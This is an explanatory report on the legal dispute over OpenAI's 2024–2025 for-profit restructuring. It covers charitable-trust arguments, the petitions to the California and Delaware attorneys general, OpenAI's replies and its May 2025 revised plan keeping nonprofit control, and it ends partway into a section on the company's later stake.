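# Lee Hepner and the charitable-asset case against OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

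## Who is Lee Hepner, and what is on record of his opposition to the restructuring?

Lee Hepner is a California antitrust lawyer and Senior Legal Counsel at the American Economic Liberties Project (AELP), an advocacy group that campaigns against monopoly. OpenAI, which develops the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2024 its leaders proposed a restructuring that would take the business out of the charity's control. Critics argued that the business, and the power to direct it, belonged to the charity, and that the law reserved both for a public purpose. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan or set terms for it.

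Neither Hepner nor AELP appears to have made a public statement on this restructuring. In April 2025 a coalition of foundations, unions and nonprofits sent California's attorney general the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), and a group that included AI researchers addressed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These were the two main appeals against the plan, and Hepner and AELP signed neither. This report therefore takes the argument about charitable assets from the people who made it.

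Hepner began in civil litigation, representing plaintiffs in labor and First Amendment cases, according to The Capitol Forum's *Lee Hepner*, a speaker biography. For the past decade he has worked in and out of government on policies about corporate power. He and William J. McGee argued for a return to airline regulation in an essay that appears on his author page, ProMarket's *Lee Hepner*. Legal Talk Network's *Lee Hepner* lists him as a guest on a June 2024 podcast about the federal antitrust suit against the concert company Live Nation and its ticket seller, Ticketmaster.

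The American Economic Liberties Project says it wants an economy in which businesses "succeed on the merits of their ideas and hard work" and monopolists cannot abuse workers, farmers or consumers. In April 2026 it celebrated a jury's verdict that Live Nation-Ticketmaster is an illegal monopoly, and supported sellers who were boycotting Amazon's advertising business.

OpenAI has come up in that work as a competition issue. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and the AI developer Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships and investments. Matt Stoller, research director at the American Economic Liberties Project (AELP), welcomed the inquiry in the group's *FTC Hones in on Big Tech’s Quasi-Mergers with AI Firms* (2024). He complained that large technology firms, knowing they could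 not buy the leading AI companies, were "exerting influence without formally calling it an acquisition".

Hepner has also commented on AI policy. On 14 May 2025, a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state and local regulation of AI. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *House Republican Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025), Hepner called it a "sweeping and reckless attempt" to shield powerful corporations from accountability.

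Neither statement shows what its speaker thought of OpenAI's restructuring. Antitrust lawyers ask whether a deal weakens competition, while a charity regulator asks whether the charity's property still serves the purpose for which donors gave it, which doesn't depend on how many competitors OpenAI has. Someone could object to Microsoft's influence over OpenAI without having an opinion on who should own OpenAI's shares.

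Many others did object to the restructuring publicly. The *List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the consumer group Public Citizen in September 2024, the technology company Meta that December, California nonprofits in January and April 2025, and separate April filings by AI researchers and former OpenAI staff. It does not include AELP. Neither AELP nor Hepner signed the coalition's earlier letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 29 January. The Economic Security Project, whose name is easily confused with AELP's, did sign it. A press release from the Economic Security Project shows that its affiliate Economic Security California belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, the name the coalition later took.

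Objectors also went to court. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued OpenAI over its turn toward profit, and Fortune (2025) reported in April that 12 former employees had asked the judge to hear them in the case. AELP took no part in their request.

### The charity of 2015 and the company of 2019

Sam Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others set up OpenAI, Inc., the OpenAI nonprofit, as a Delaware charity in December 2015. It has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025, when the company completed its restructuring, as its chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Backers promised the charity $1 billion. It is unclear how much of that arrived, though Musk and OpenAI agree that he gave $44 or $45 million over the first five years.

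The founders' mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a letter defending its plans to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) recalled that the founders thought a public charity was the most effective vehicle for this mission. When asked in 2015 why OpenAI should not try to make a profit, Altman answered that the "misaligned incentives there would be suboptimal to the world as a whole".

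Everything a charity owns, including any right to control a company, is part of its charitable assets. The law reserves these assets for the charitable purpose stated in its founding documents, and lawyers call the legal duty attached to them a charitable trust. A charity has no shareholders to sue when directors neglect that duty, so a state attorney general can enforce it for the public.

OpenAI, Inc. is also subject to section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which exempts charities from income tax but prohibits private inurement, meaning that a charity's earnings must not go to insiders or other private persons. A charity can pay its staff a reasonable salary, but it can't give its profits to them or to outside investors.

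OpenAI's founders wrote both ideas into the certificate of incorporation they filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. They declared the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes and barred its income and assets from benefiting any private person. The corporation was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. It would also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning it would publish its work for anyone to use. OpenAI later amended the clause and dropped the open-source commitment.

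By 2019 the research was going well and had become expensive. A nonprofit can take donations but cannot sell a stake in itself, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors, and moved its staff, work product and computing resources there. Under this capped-profit structure, investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $1 million, for example, might take out $100 million before the charity received any of the return on that stake. Microsoft became the largest investor. According to the San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners, Microsoft invested $10 billion and had a 49 percent stake, along with a share of up to 75 percent of profits until it recovered its money.

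The arrangement stayed within charity law because the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could, at least on paper, put the mission before the investors' returns. Even the April 2025 petitioners agreed that this made the 2019 transfer technically acceptable.

In November 2023 the board tried to use that control and dismissed Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire him and any OpenAI employee who wanted to leave. Altman returned, and several directors who had opposed him resigned under pressure, according to what the San Francisco Foundation and its allies told California in January 2025. The episode left the nonprofit's legal powers unchanged but raised doubts about how effective they were in practice, and the critics relied on it heavily.

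### The plan of 27 December 2024

On December 27, OpenAI published its proposal to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, which do not cap what their holders can earn. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. For the new company, that benefit would be OpenAI's existing mission.

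The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old subsidiary for shares in the new company, and OpenAI said, "The PBC will run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also describes the first proposal as one that would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit side.

For example, suppose a new model is ready to sell, but some of its developers want six more months of safety testing. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board could order the delay based on the mission alone. The December plan would give that decision to the PBC's directors, who would have to weigh the mission against the shareholders' loss. The nonprofit could vote its shares like any other investor, but it could not order the delay itself.

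A PBC's duty to balance is also hard for outsiders to enforce. According to the January letter, only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance, and Delaware's attorney general cannot. The nonprofit would have had some recourse as a shareholder, but the right to sue over a decision already made is much weaker than the power to make it.

OpenAI says it changed its structure because it was pursuing its mission against intense competition from companies devoted to private gain. Press reports in late 2024 valued OpenAI at as much as $157 billion. If its assets were charitable, the price at which the nonprofit gave up control mattered as much as the loss of control itself. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, addressed the question of payment on the day of the announcement, in the group's *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets’ Value to Independent Charity*.

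In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a revised plan under which the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. That October, California closed its review with a memorandum of understanding, and Delaware with a statement of no objection.

### Why two states had a say

Delaware has a claim because the founders incorporated the nonprofit there. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's lawyers in October 2024, when the conversion was known only from press reports, and asked for more information. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) noted that Jennings could in theory challenge the plan, on which billions of dollars of investment depended.

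Under California law, the attorney general supervises charities that operate in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, registered to do business there in January 2016, and joined the state's Registry of Charitable Trusts in 2017. The April petitioners also argued that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and had little or no contact with Delaware beyond the paperwork.

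Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had opened an investigation before the December plan appeared. In a letter dated 6 December 2024, his office asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit, given that it had irrevocably dedicated them to charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). The attorney general can require a charity's representatives to give information under oath and can ask a court to halt a transaction.

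Fortune reported that OpenAI needed approval from both offices and had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The January coalition told Bonta that only his office had the power to protect the assets, and asked him to go to court.

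## What was the charitable-asset argument put to the attorneys general?

The critics' argument had four premises:

1. OpenAI's founders irrevocably dedicated the nonprofit's property to a charitable purpose.
2. A charity holds such property in trust for that purpose.
3. The attorney general has a duty to enforce the trust.
4. The December 2024 plan would move control of the property, and most of the profit from it, into private hands.

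Courts had already settled most of the law on charitable trusts, so the dispute was mainly about what OpenAI's nonprofit owned and whether the restructuring would take it away.

### The trust and who enforces it

In January 2024, almost a year before OpenAI published its plan, Public Citizen (2024) asked Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to investigate the nonprofit. The group relied on *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), in which the California Supreme Court ruled that a charitable corporation holds all its assets in trust for its declared purpose, as if a donor had given them on that condition. For OpenAI, the rule would cover software written by the charity's researchers as well as donated money.

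The trust also ties the assets to one purpose. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a California appeals court ruled that a charity that had long run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics. The court considered only whether the clinics fitted the charity's own charter, not whether they were a good cause. This mattered for OpenAI because the nonprofit would fund projects in health care, education and science under the December plan.

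Bonta's office started from the same doctrine. In a December 2024 letter, it cited a "responsibility to protect assets held in charitable trust" and asked OpenAI what the assets were worth. The office wanted an answer by 8 January, but would not tell The Markup whether it had received one.

In their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers assumed for the sake of argument that the trust covered everything the nonprofit owned. They added that a court had yet to decide whether Elon Musk's early donations had created an enforceable trust. They also pointed out that the cases the critics cited looked nothing like OpenAI's. One involved fraudulent telemarketers, and two involved charities accused of handing assets to their own members. Those differences are real, but the critics cited the cases for a general rule about charitable property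 that doesn't depend on fraud.

The duty to enforce is equally well established. California's Government Code gives its attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, and Delaware's Supreme Court assigned that state's attorney general the same task in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991).

It was less clear which state's law applied. Courts usually leave a corporation's internal affairs to the state where it incorporated. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners accepted that Delaware law governed OpenAI's bylaws and board meetings, but argued that California had the closer connection to the trust. OpenAI declined to argue the question while it was cooperating with both offices.

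### The petition of 9 April 2025

The more than 50 petitioners traced the harm to 2019. By then the charity owned valuable research, including the text generator GPT-2, and had used tax-exempt donations to recruit a team of leading scientists. The charity received almost $50 million in donations and grants in 2018 alone. OpenAI then moved most of these assets into its for-profit subsidiary. The petitioners accepted the transfer only because the nonprofit's board kept control, and said OpenAI should have reported it to the attorney general.

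OpenAI replied that the nonprofit had received fair value for its assets. It said the nonprofit got an equity stake with a capped return, sized by an independent valuation, in addition to its right to whatever remained after investors reached their caps. The company also said it had reported the change to California, though the filing it cites dates from November 2020, some 20 months after the change. The petitioners had complained that outsiders could not check the size of the nonprofit's stake or how OpenAI had negotiated it. OpenAI's reply gave no figure for the valuation, and outsiders still could not check either.

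If the board's control made the 2019 transfer lawful, it matters whether that control was real. The petitioners therefore wrote at length about November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back. By their account, the directors believed he had misled them about safety procedures and had not told them that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments. Investors and staff with money at stake then reversed the decision. The petitioners concluded that the board could no longer protect the charity's assets. At least one of their details is doubtful. They wrote that directors learned of GPT-2's full release from Twitter, but the article they cite is about ChatGPT.

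OpenAI called it "outrageous" to suggest that its employees had backed Altman for the money. It said virtually all of them supported him, and that the nonprofit had since added five independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Public Citizen had noted that Altman's departure endangered a planned sale of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation. This gave them a financial reason to back him, but doesn't establish that they acted for that reason.

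The petitioners also objected to OpenAI dropping its open-source commitment in 2020, soon after Microsoft became its partner. They argued that OpenAI could not lawfully use earlier donations, or anything built with them, for the charity's amended purpose. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that the original clause applied only where appropriate, and that in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever had proposed, with Musk's agreement, that the organization become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI.

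The petitioners' other main charge was private inurement. They said that once Microsoft had recovered its investment, it would take 49 percent of profits, up to a cap of apparently $92 billion, while the nonprofit would get 2 percent. They admitted that the terms were not entirely public, and their figures came from press reports and investment commentary. They cited a 1979 decision in which the US Tax Court found that a charity existed to subsidize for-profit companies, despite its formal independence.

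OpenAI answered that a charity may own a business that enriches employees and investors, provided the charity keeps control. Its example was the Mozilla Foundation, whose for-profit subsidiary develops the Firefox browser and has worked with Google and Yahoo. The comparison is limited because those companies had search deals with Mozilla, while Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits. OpenAI's argument about who should decide was better, because Bonta's own office had said in April that questions of federal tax status were for the Internal Revenue Service. But the charitable trust claim did not depend on the tax claim, so Bonta could pursue it separately.

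The petitioners asked Bonta to investigate with the help of forensic accountants and then sue. They wanted a court to block the restructuring until OpenAI had resolved their concerns. They also wanted the charity's assets, including its right to control the company, to be valued at no less than $97.4 billion, and all the assets to go to charities independent of OpenAI.

### The health-care precedent and the price of control

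The model for this remedy came from the 1990s, when many nonprofit hospitals and health insurers became for-profit companies. Blue Cross of California moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, and the state made it give more than $3 billion to health foundations. The business could then seek profits, but the public kept the value the charity had built up. Public Citizen called the case a blueprint for OpenAI.

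OpenAI rejected the comparison because the nonprofit was not converting into a company and because California had acted in the health-care cases under statutes written for health facilities. Bonta could not use those statutes against an AI developer, which limits the precedent's legal force. He would have had to rely on general charity law, which still requires a charity that dissolves or converts to pass its assets to another charity with a similar purpose.

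Applying the model to OpenAI would also require a price. Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, dated 30 September 2024, began with the control premium, the extra amount that buyers pay for the power to run a company. The group put this at 20 to 30 percent of a company's value in normal deals. Press reports valued OpenAI at $150 billion, so the low end came to:

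0.20 × $150 billion = $30 billion

This calculation left out the nonprofit's own stake and its right to profits above the investors' caps. The group also thought the premium should be higher than usual, because a buyer could turn a business run for humanity's benefit into one run for profit. By spring 2025 OpenAI's valuation had reached $300 billion, which would raise the result of the same calculation to $60 billion.

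The petitioners' figure of $97.4 billion came from Musk, who joined a group of investors in offering $97.375 billion for the nonprofit's assets on 10 February 2025. OpenAI's board unanimously refused four days later, and the company called the bid a sham. The offer letter contained no evidence of financing. One backer had committed only $5 million, and suggested on television that the aim was to get a look inside OpenAI. The company also traced the price to a character called 974 Praf in a science-fiction novel.

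Musk's lawyer later wrote that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed unchanged, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. A rival's offer on those terms is weak evidence of what the assets would fetch, but OpenAI had not published its own valuation of the right of control.

### The open letter and control that no price can replace

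Later in April, a group of legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees wrote to both attorneys general in Not for Private Gain (2025). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, all Nobel laureates. The group did not think a fair price would solve the problem.

The signatories argued that building AGI is one way to pursue the charity's stated purpose, and that the nonprofit may have to slow down or stop building it if this is necessary for humanity's benefit. Controlling a leading AI company gives the charity the power to do so. They held that no amount of money could now buy the same influence over how AGI is developed.

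They next cited *Oberly v. Kirby*, in which the Delaware court held that those who run a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that clearly threatens those goals is beyond the corporation's legal powers, even if directors with no personal interest approve it. So if giving up control would threaten OpenAI's purpose, its board had no power to agree to it at any price. The duty is settled Delaware law, but whether this plan would breach it was a matter of judgment, and the signatories cited no decision on comparable facts.

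The closest case they found was from Pennsylvania, where the attorney general sued in 2002 to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. That ruling does not bind judges in Delaware or California.

The signatories also offered an analogy. Suppose a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology had controlled the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and had sold that control to a company in 1943 to pay for other good works. The nonprofit would have been rich but would have had no say over the bomb. The analogy works best if OpenAI is as far ahead of its rivals as the Manhattan Project was. If several companies might build AGI, controlling one of them does less for the mission, though it may still do more than a grant-making budget would.

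Not for Private Gain listed six safeguards that it believed were at risk:

| Safeguard | Under the 2019 structure | Under the December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Reportedly no |
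| A majority of the board is independent | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI, once developed, belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Yes | Unknown |

Under OpenAI's published plan, the mission would lose its priority and the enforceable duty would end. The signatories inferred the loss of the other safeguards from press reports or from OpenAI's silence about them.

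### Assets moved out or control kept in

Both April appeals asked for a halt to the December plan, but their backers wanted different things afterwards. The petitioners no longer trusted OpenAI's board and wanted to move the charity's wealth somewhere safer. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* (2025) that "we are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit". He wanted a proper account of the assets and an independent charity at the end of the process.

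The open letter's signatories wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge. They acknowledged that its control had failed in practice, but argued that the attorneys general should enforce OpenAI's commitment to nonprofit control rather than let the company drop it. They asked for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and for a board with its own staff, budget and expertise.

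The petitioners' and signatories' remedies could each defeat the other group's aim. If OpenAI paid $97.4 billion to independent charities and was released from nonprofit control, the petitioners would get much of what they asked for, but nobody with a legal duty to humanity would control the company. If the nonprofit kept control under the same directors, the assets would remain with people the petitioners considered unable to protect them. The health-care precedent suits the petitioners better, since a foundation can improve health without owning an insurer. The signatories denied that a foundation could similarly pursue OpenAI's AGI mission without controlling the company.

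Public Citizen wanted to dissolve the nonprofit. In a late 2024 letter to both attorneys general, *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*, it argued that the nonprofit could not bargain fairly with its own subsidiary, because Altman sat on the nonprofit's board and would run the company on the other side of the deal. Weissman, the group's co-president, wanted any payment to go to a new charity with no ties to OpenAI.

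Weissman did not think money was enough either. In the September letter, he proposed that OpenAI pay for an expert panel to decide when the company had achieved AGI. He saw a strong case for transferring the technology to the State of California at that point. Failing that, he wanted the state and federal governments to get free licenses. He acknowledged that this was "unorthodox and complicated".

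In a letter of 12 December 2024, Meta also asked Bonta to stop OpenAI's restructuring, according to The Markup, which cited a Wall Street Journal report. Meta warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if startups could enjoy a charity's tax advantages until they were ready to make money. The petitioners made the same point about tax four months later. Meta competes with OpenAI, however, and stood to gain if OpenAI found it harder to raise money. Meta itself planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, largely on AI.

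### OpenAI's case for the original plan

On the day the petition appeared, OpenAI said in its court filing against Musk that it was restructuring mainly because of the cost of computing power. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 67 times as much computing power as training GPT-3 had three years earlier. Every significant competitor could offer investors and staff ordinary shares, while OpenAI offered an unfamiliar kind of stake with capped returns. Some investors had insisted on a right to take their money back, with interest, if OpenAI did not simplify its structure. OpenAI argued that if it could not raise enough money, companies without its mission would reach AGI first.

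OpenAI also argued the charity would gain, because its shares in the new company would make it one of the best-funded in history. A spokesman told KQED, "We’re not selling it, we’re doubling down on its work." In reply to the open letter, the company said its for-profit arm would be a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic and Musk's xAI, but OpenAI would still have a nonprofit arm, MarketBeat reported.

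The need for capital is the strongest part of this case, because control of a company that has fallen far behind would do little for the mission. But it is a better argument for issuing ordinary shares than for ending the nonprofit's control. Not for Private Gain noted that investors had complained about the capital structure, and that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying it required ending that control. The signatories also denied that the charity would gain from the exchange. It would receive shares in return for an economic interest it already had, and apparently nothing for giving up control.

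By the time OpenAI answered the petition on 15 May, it had dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, so its lawyers could dismiss the proposed injunction and valuation as remedies for a sale that was not going to happen. They also said that the charity's assets were "principally" its equity in the subsidiary, and that nobody had diverted that equity. The petitioners had counted the right to run the business as an asset too. On OpenAI's description, the charity would lose nothing in a fair exchange of shares. If the right of control also counts, as the petitioners and Public Citizen maintained, the December plan would have taken something valuable from the charity without a stated price.

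No authority had resolved that disagreement by the end of April. In March, a federal judge had denied Musk's request to block the restructuring, finding that he had not met the burden of proof for such an extraordinary order. A California bill that would have stopped the conversion had been amended to deal with aircraft liens instead. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's lawsuit but continued its own investigation.

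## Did OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025 meet the objections?

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI said its nonprofit would keep control of the business, dropping the part of its December plan that critics had attacked most. The for-profit subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, so investors' returns would no longer be capped. The revision addressed the charge that the charity was giving up control, but it left open whether the company's directors would still have to put the mission ahead of profit.

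Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, attributed the change to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The Delaware Attorney General's Office (2025) later wrote that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta.

Sam Altman told employees that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to make its services widely available. He thought the profit cap had suited a world with one dominant AGI project, but not one with many. But if competition holds profits down, few investors would reach their caps anyway. OpenAI's better argument was that investors and staff understand ordinary shares.

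On a call with reporters, Taylor said the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the nonprofit's own board members at first. He would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* that Altman said raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company", but that the new plan was "well over the bar" for fundraising. His remark supports the argument the open letter's signatories had made in April that OpenAI could simplify its shares without ending the nonprofit's control.

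### The terms in the letter of 15 May

Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers gave Bonta more detail. The nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason. The PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company. In exchange for its economic interest in the old subsidiary, the nonprofit would receive a substantial block of shares. It would also have access to the PBC's technology and staff.

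These terms were much better for the charity than the December plan, under which it would have been one shareholder among many. Unlike Anthropic and xAI, the new PBC would be controlled by a charity. The terms also weakened the April petition, which had objected to a change of control. Public Citizen had estimated the premium for control at $30 billion or more, but nobody would owe it if the nonprofit kept control.

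The lawyers also explained why OpenAI would not keep the 2019 structure. GPT-3, released in 2020, had taken more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 two years earlier, and Google had committed $75 billion to AI. According to the letter, many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because OpenAI could not offer them conventional shares, and those who did invest had done so on the condition that OpenAI change its structure.

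The journalist Garrison Lovely, who obtained the letter, pointed out in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since a round can attract more money than a company wants even if many investors stay away. But in that case the old structure had not yet stopped OpenAI from raising what it needed.

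Lovely also inferred from the word "access" that the nonprofit would only license OpenAI's technology, as a commercial partner does. But the subsidiary had held OpenAI's research since 2019, so the change for existing technology was smaller than Lovely's reading suggests. The change mattered more for AGI, which was to belong to the nonprofit under the 2019 structure.

In ProMarket's *OpenAI Abandons Move to For-Profit Status After Backlash. Now What?* (2025), Rose Chan Loui, who heads a center on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had listed questions she needed answered. The letter answered her question about who would choose the PBC's board. It did not explain who would choose the nonprofit's future directors or how the directors would stay informed about the PBC's research.

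### Choosing directors and setting their duties

Directors owe duties to the company they serve, whoever appointed them. The nonprofit could therefore choose every member of the PBC's board, and those members still would not have to put the nonprofit's charitable purpose first.

OpenAI had dealt with this problem by contract. Its subsidiary was a limited liability company (LLC) whose operating agreement gave the duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit also wholly owned the entity that managed the LLC, so it could run the business directly. When it did, the attorneys general could hold the nonprofit's board to the charitable purpose.

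Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets different rules for a PBC. Directors must balance the public benefit with the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects, but the statute does not put the public benefit first. A director satisfies this duty by making an informed and disinterested decision that is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Shareholders can sue over the balance only if they own at least 2 percent of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 percent.

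In the earlier example, the developers of a finished model want six more months of safety testing. Suppose the delay would cost $3 billion in sales. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board would ask whether waiting served the mission better than releasing the model. The $3 billion would matter only if it could help the mission, such as by paying for research. OpenAI had warned investors that it might never make a profit, so they could not insist on an immediate release. If the board released the model just to enrich investors, the attorneys general could act against the board for neglecting the charity's purpose.

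In a default PBC, the company's directors would have to weigh the shareholders' $3 billion against the mission and the risk to the public. They could lawfully delay the model or release it. The nonprofit still could not order a delay, but it could replace the directors.

In its follow-up to the April open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that dismissing directors would not solve the problem, because their replacements would face the same facts under the same duty and might have to make the same choice. This probably understates the nonprofit's power. The statute gives directors so much discretion that it would rarely force them to choose profit, and a determined nonprofit could look for replacements willing to wait.

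A Delaware court confirmed how wide that discretion is in July 2026, when it decided the first case on the duties of PBC directors. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco describe the ruling in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Shareholders had sued over a financing deal that would raise two investors' combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. The court dismissed the claims. It held that even in a sale of control, PBC directors must balance all three interests rather than just get shareholders the best price, and it applied the statute's protection for informed, disinterested decisions. After this ruling, a shareholder would probably struggle as much to overturn a hasty release as a safety delay.

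The nonprofit's power to dismiss directors is also effective only if the nonprofit is willing to use it. If the same people sat on both boards, they would balance the three interests as PBC directors, then judge their own decision as directors of the charity, and they would have to dismiss themselves to enforce the mission.

### What the open letter's organizers still wanted

*Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* (Tong, 2025) reports that Not For Private Gain sent its follow-up to both attorneys general on 12 May. The five signatories included Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, and Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on public benefit corporations. They called the new plan a possible step in the right direction, but OpenAI had published so few details that they had to judge it by Delaware's default rules.

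On that basis, they went through the six safeguards from their April letter again:

| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe an enforceable duty to that purpose | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap | Reportedly no | No |
| A majority of the board is independent | Unknown | Unknown |
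| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Unknown | Unknown |

Not For Private Gain focused on the first two safeguards and gave three reasons to doubt that they would survive. PBC directors would not owe their main duty to the mission. The nonprofit would have less power over the business than it had as manager of the LLC. The attorneys general supervise only the nonprofit, so they would also lose any power it lost.

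To support its point about power, the group cited a Delaware Supreme Court ruling that a shareholder can hold most of the votes without actively controlling the company. Shareholders elect directors and vote on major transactions, but they do not decide when to release a product.

The group noted that no reported case showed a shareholder successfully enforcing a PBC's public benefit. The 2026 suit doesn't change this, since the shareholders mainly complained about their own financial interests. As a large shareholder, OpenAI's nonprofit could sue to enforce the public benefit, and the attorneys general could press it to do so. But it could only ask the court to make the directors balance the mission against other interests, not to put the mission first.

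As its main remedy, the group wanted the PBC's certificate of incorporation to give directors and officers a primary duty to the mission, ahead of shareholders' interests. It also asked for a contract giving the nonprofit at least the powers it held over the LLC, including the power to fire directors and executives. Failing that, it wanted some other independent body to enforce the duty.

OpenAI's letter of 15 May met part of this request by confirming that the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. Tyler Whitmer, another signatory, told Obsolete he was glad to learn this but called it "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit had. The letter did not offer to change the directors' duty. OpenAI's investors had accepted a mission-first rule since 2019, so changing the duty would not necessarily have prevented OpenAI from issuing ordinary shares.

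### Critics who thought control had already failed

Public Citizen objected to the May plan for almost the opposite reason. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, thought the nonprofit's existing powers had achieved nothing, so he saw no gain in keeping them. In a statement on the day of the announcement, he called the plan "effectively a commitment to maintain the status quo". He still wanted the company to become independent after paying new charities fair value, which he put at close to $100 billion.

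Weissman said the nonprofit had done "nothing discernible" to restrain the company. This overlooks the nonprofit's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, although his quick return supports Weissman's broader point. The legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque has since reached a similar conclusion about the industry, arguing in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all resolve tensions between mission and money in favor of money, despite their different legal structures. If this is right, a mission-first clause would achieve little unless someone was prepared to enforce it.

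According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Says OpenAI Reform Proposal ‘Changes Nothing’* (2025), Elon Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the plan a "transparent dodge" that would still transfer charitable assets to private people. Hepner and AELP do not appear to have responded.

SoftBank's reaction encouraged the skeptics. It had committed $30 billion to OpenAI's latest funding round and could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. On 13 May SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said "nothing has really changed", according to NBC DFW. He added that SoftBank had expected this direction.

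Lovely quoted Goto's remark as a sign that the concession was hollow. That reading is possible, but SoftBank may have cared more about its shares than about who appointed the board. The new plan still gave investors what they wanted most, since a PBC does not limit their returns, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out. The remark shows that SoftBank could accept nonprofit control, but not how strong that control would be.

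### The stake of more than $100 billion

OpenAI's critics asked for details throughout the summer. In August, Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart, the San Francisco Foundation and many others signed an open letter asking OpenAI to explain the restructuring. The advocacy group Encode publicized the letter. Orson Aguilar, co-chair of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, complained that the company was "operating behind closed doors".

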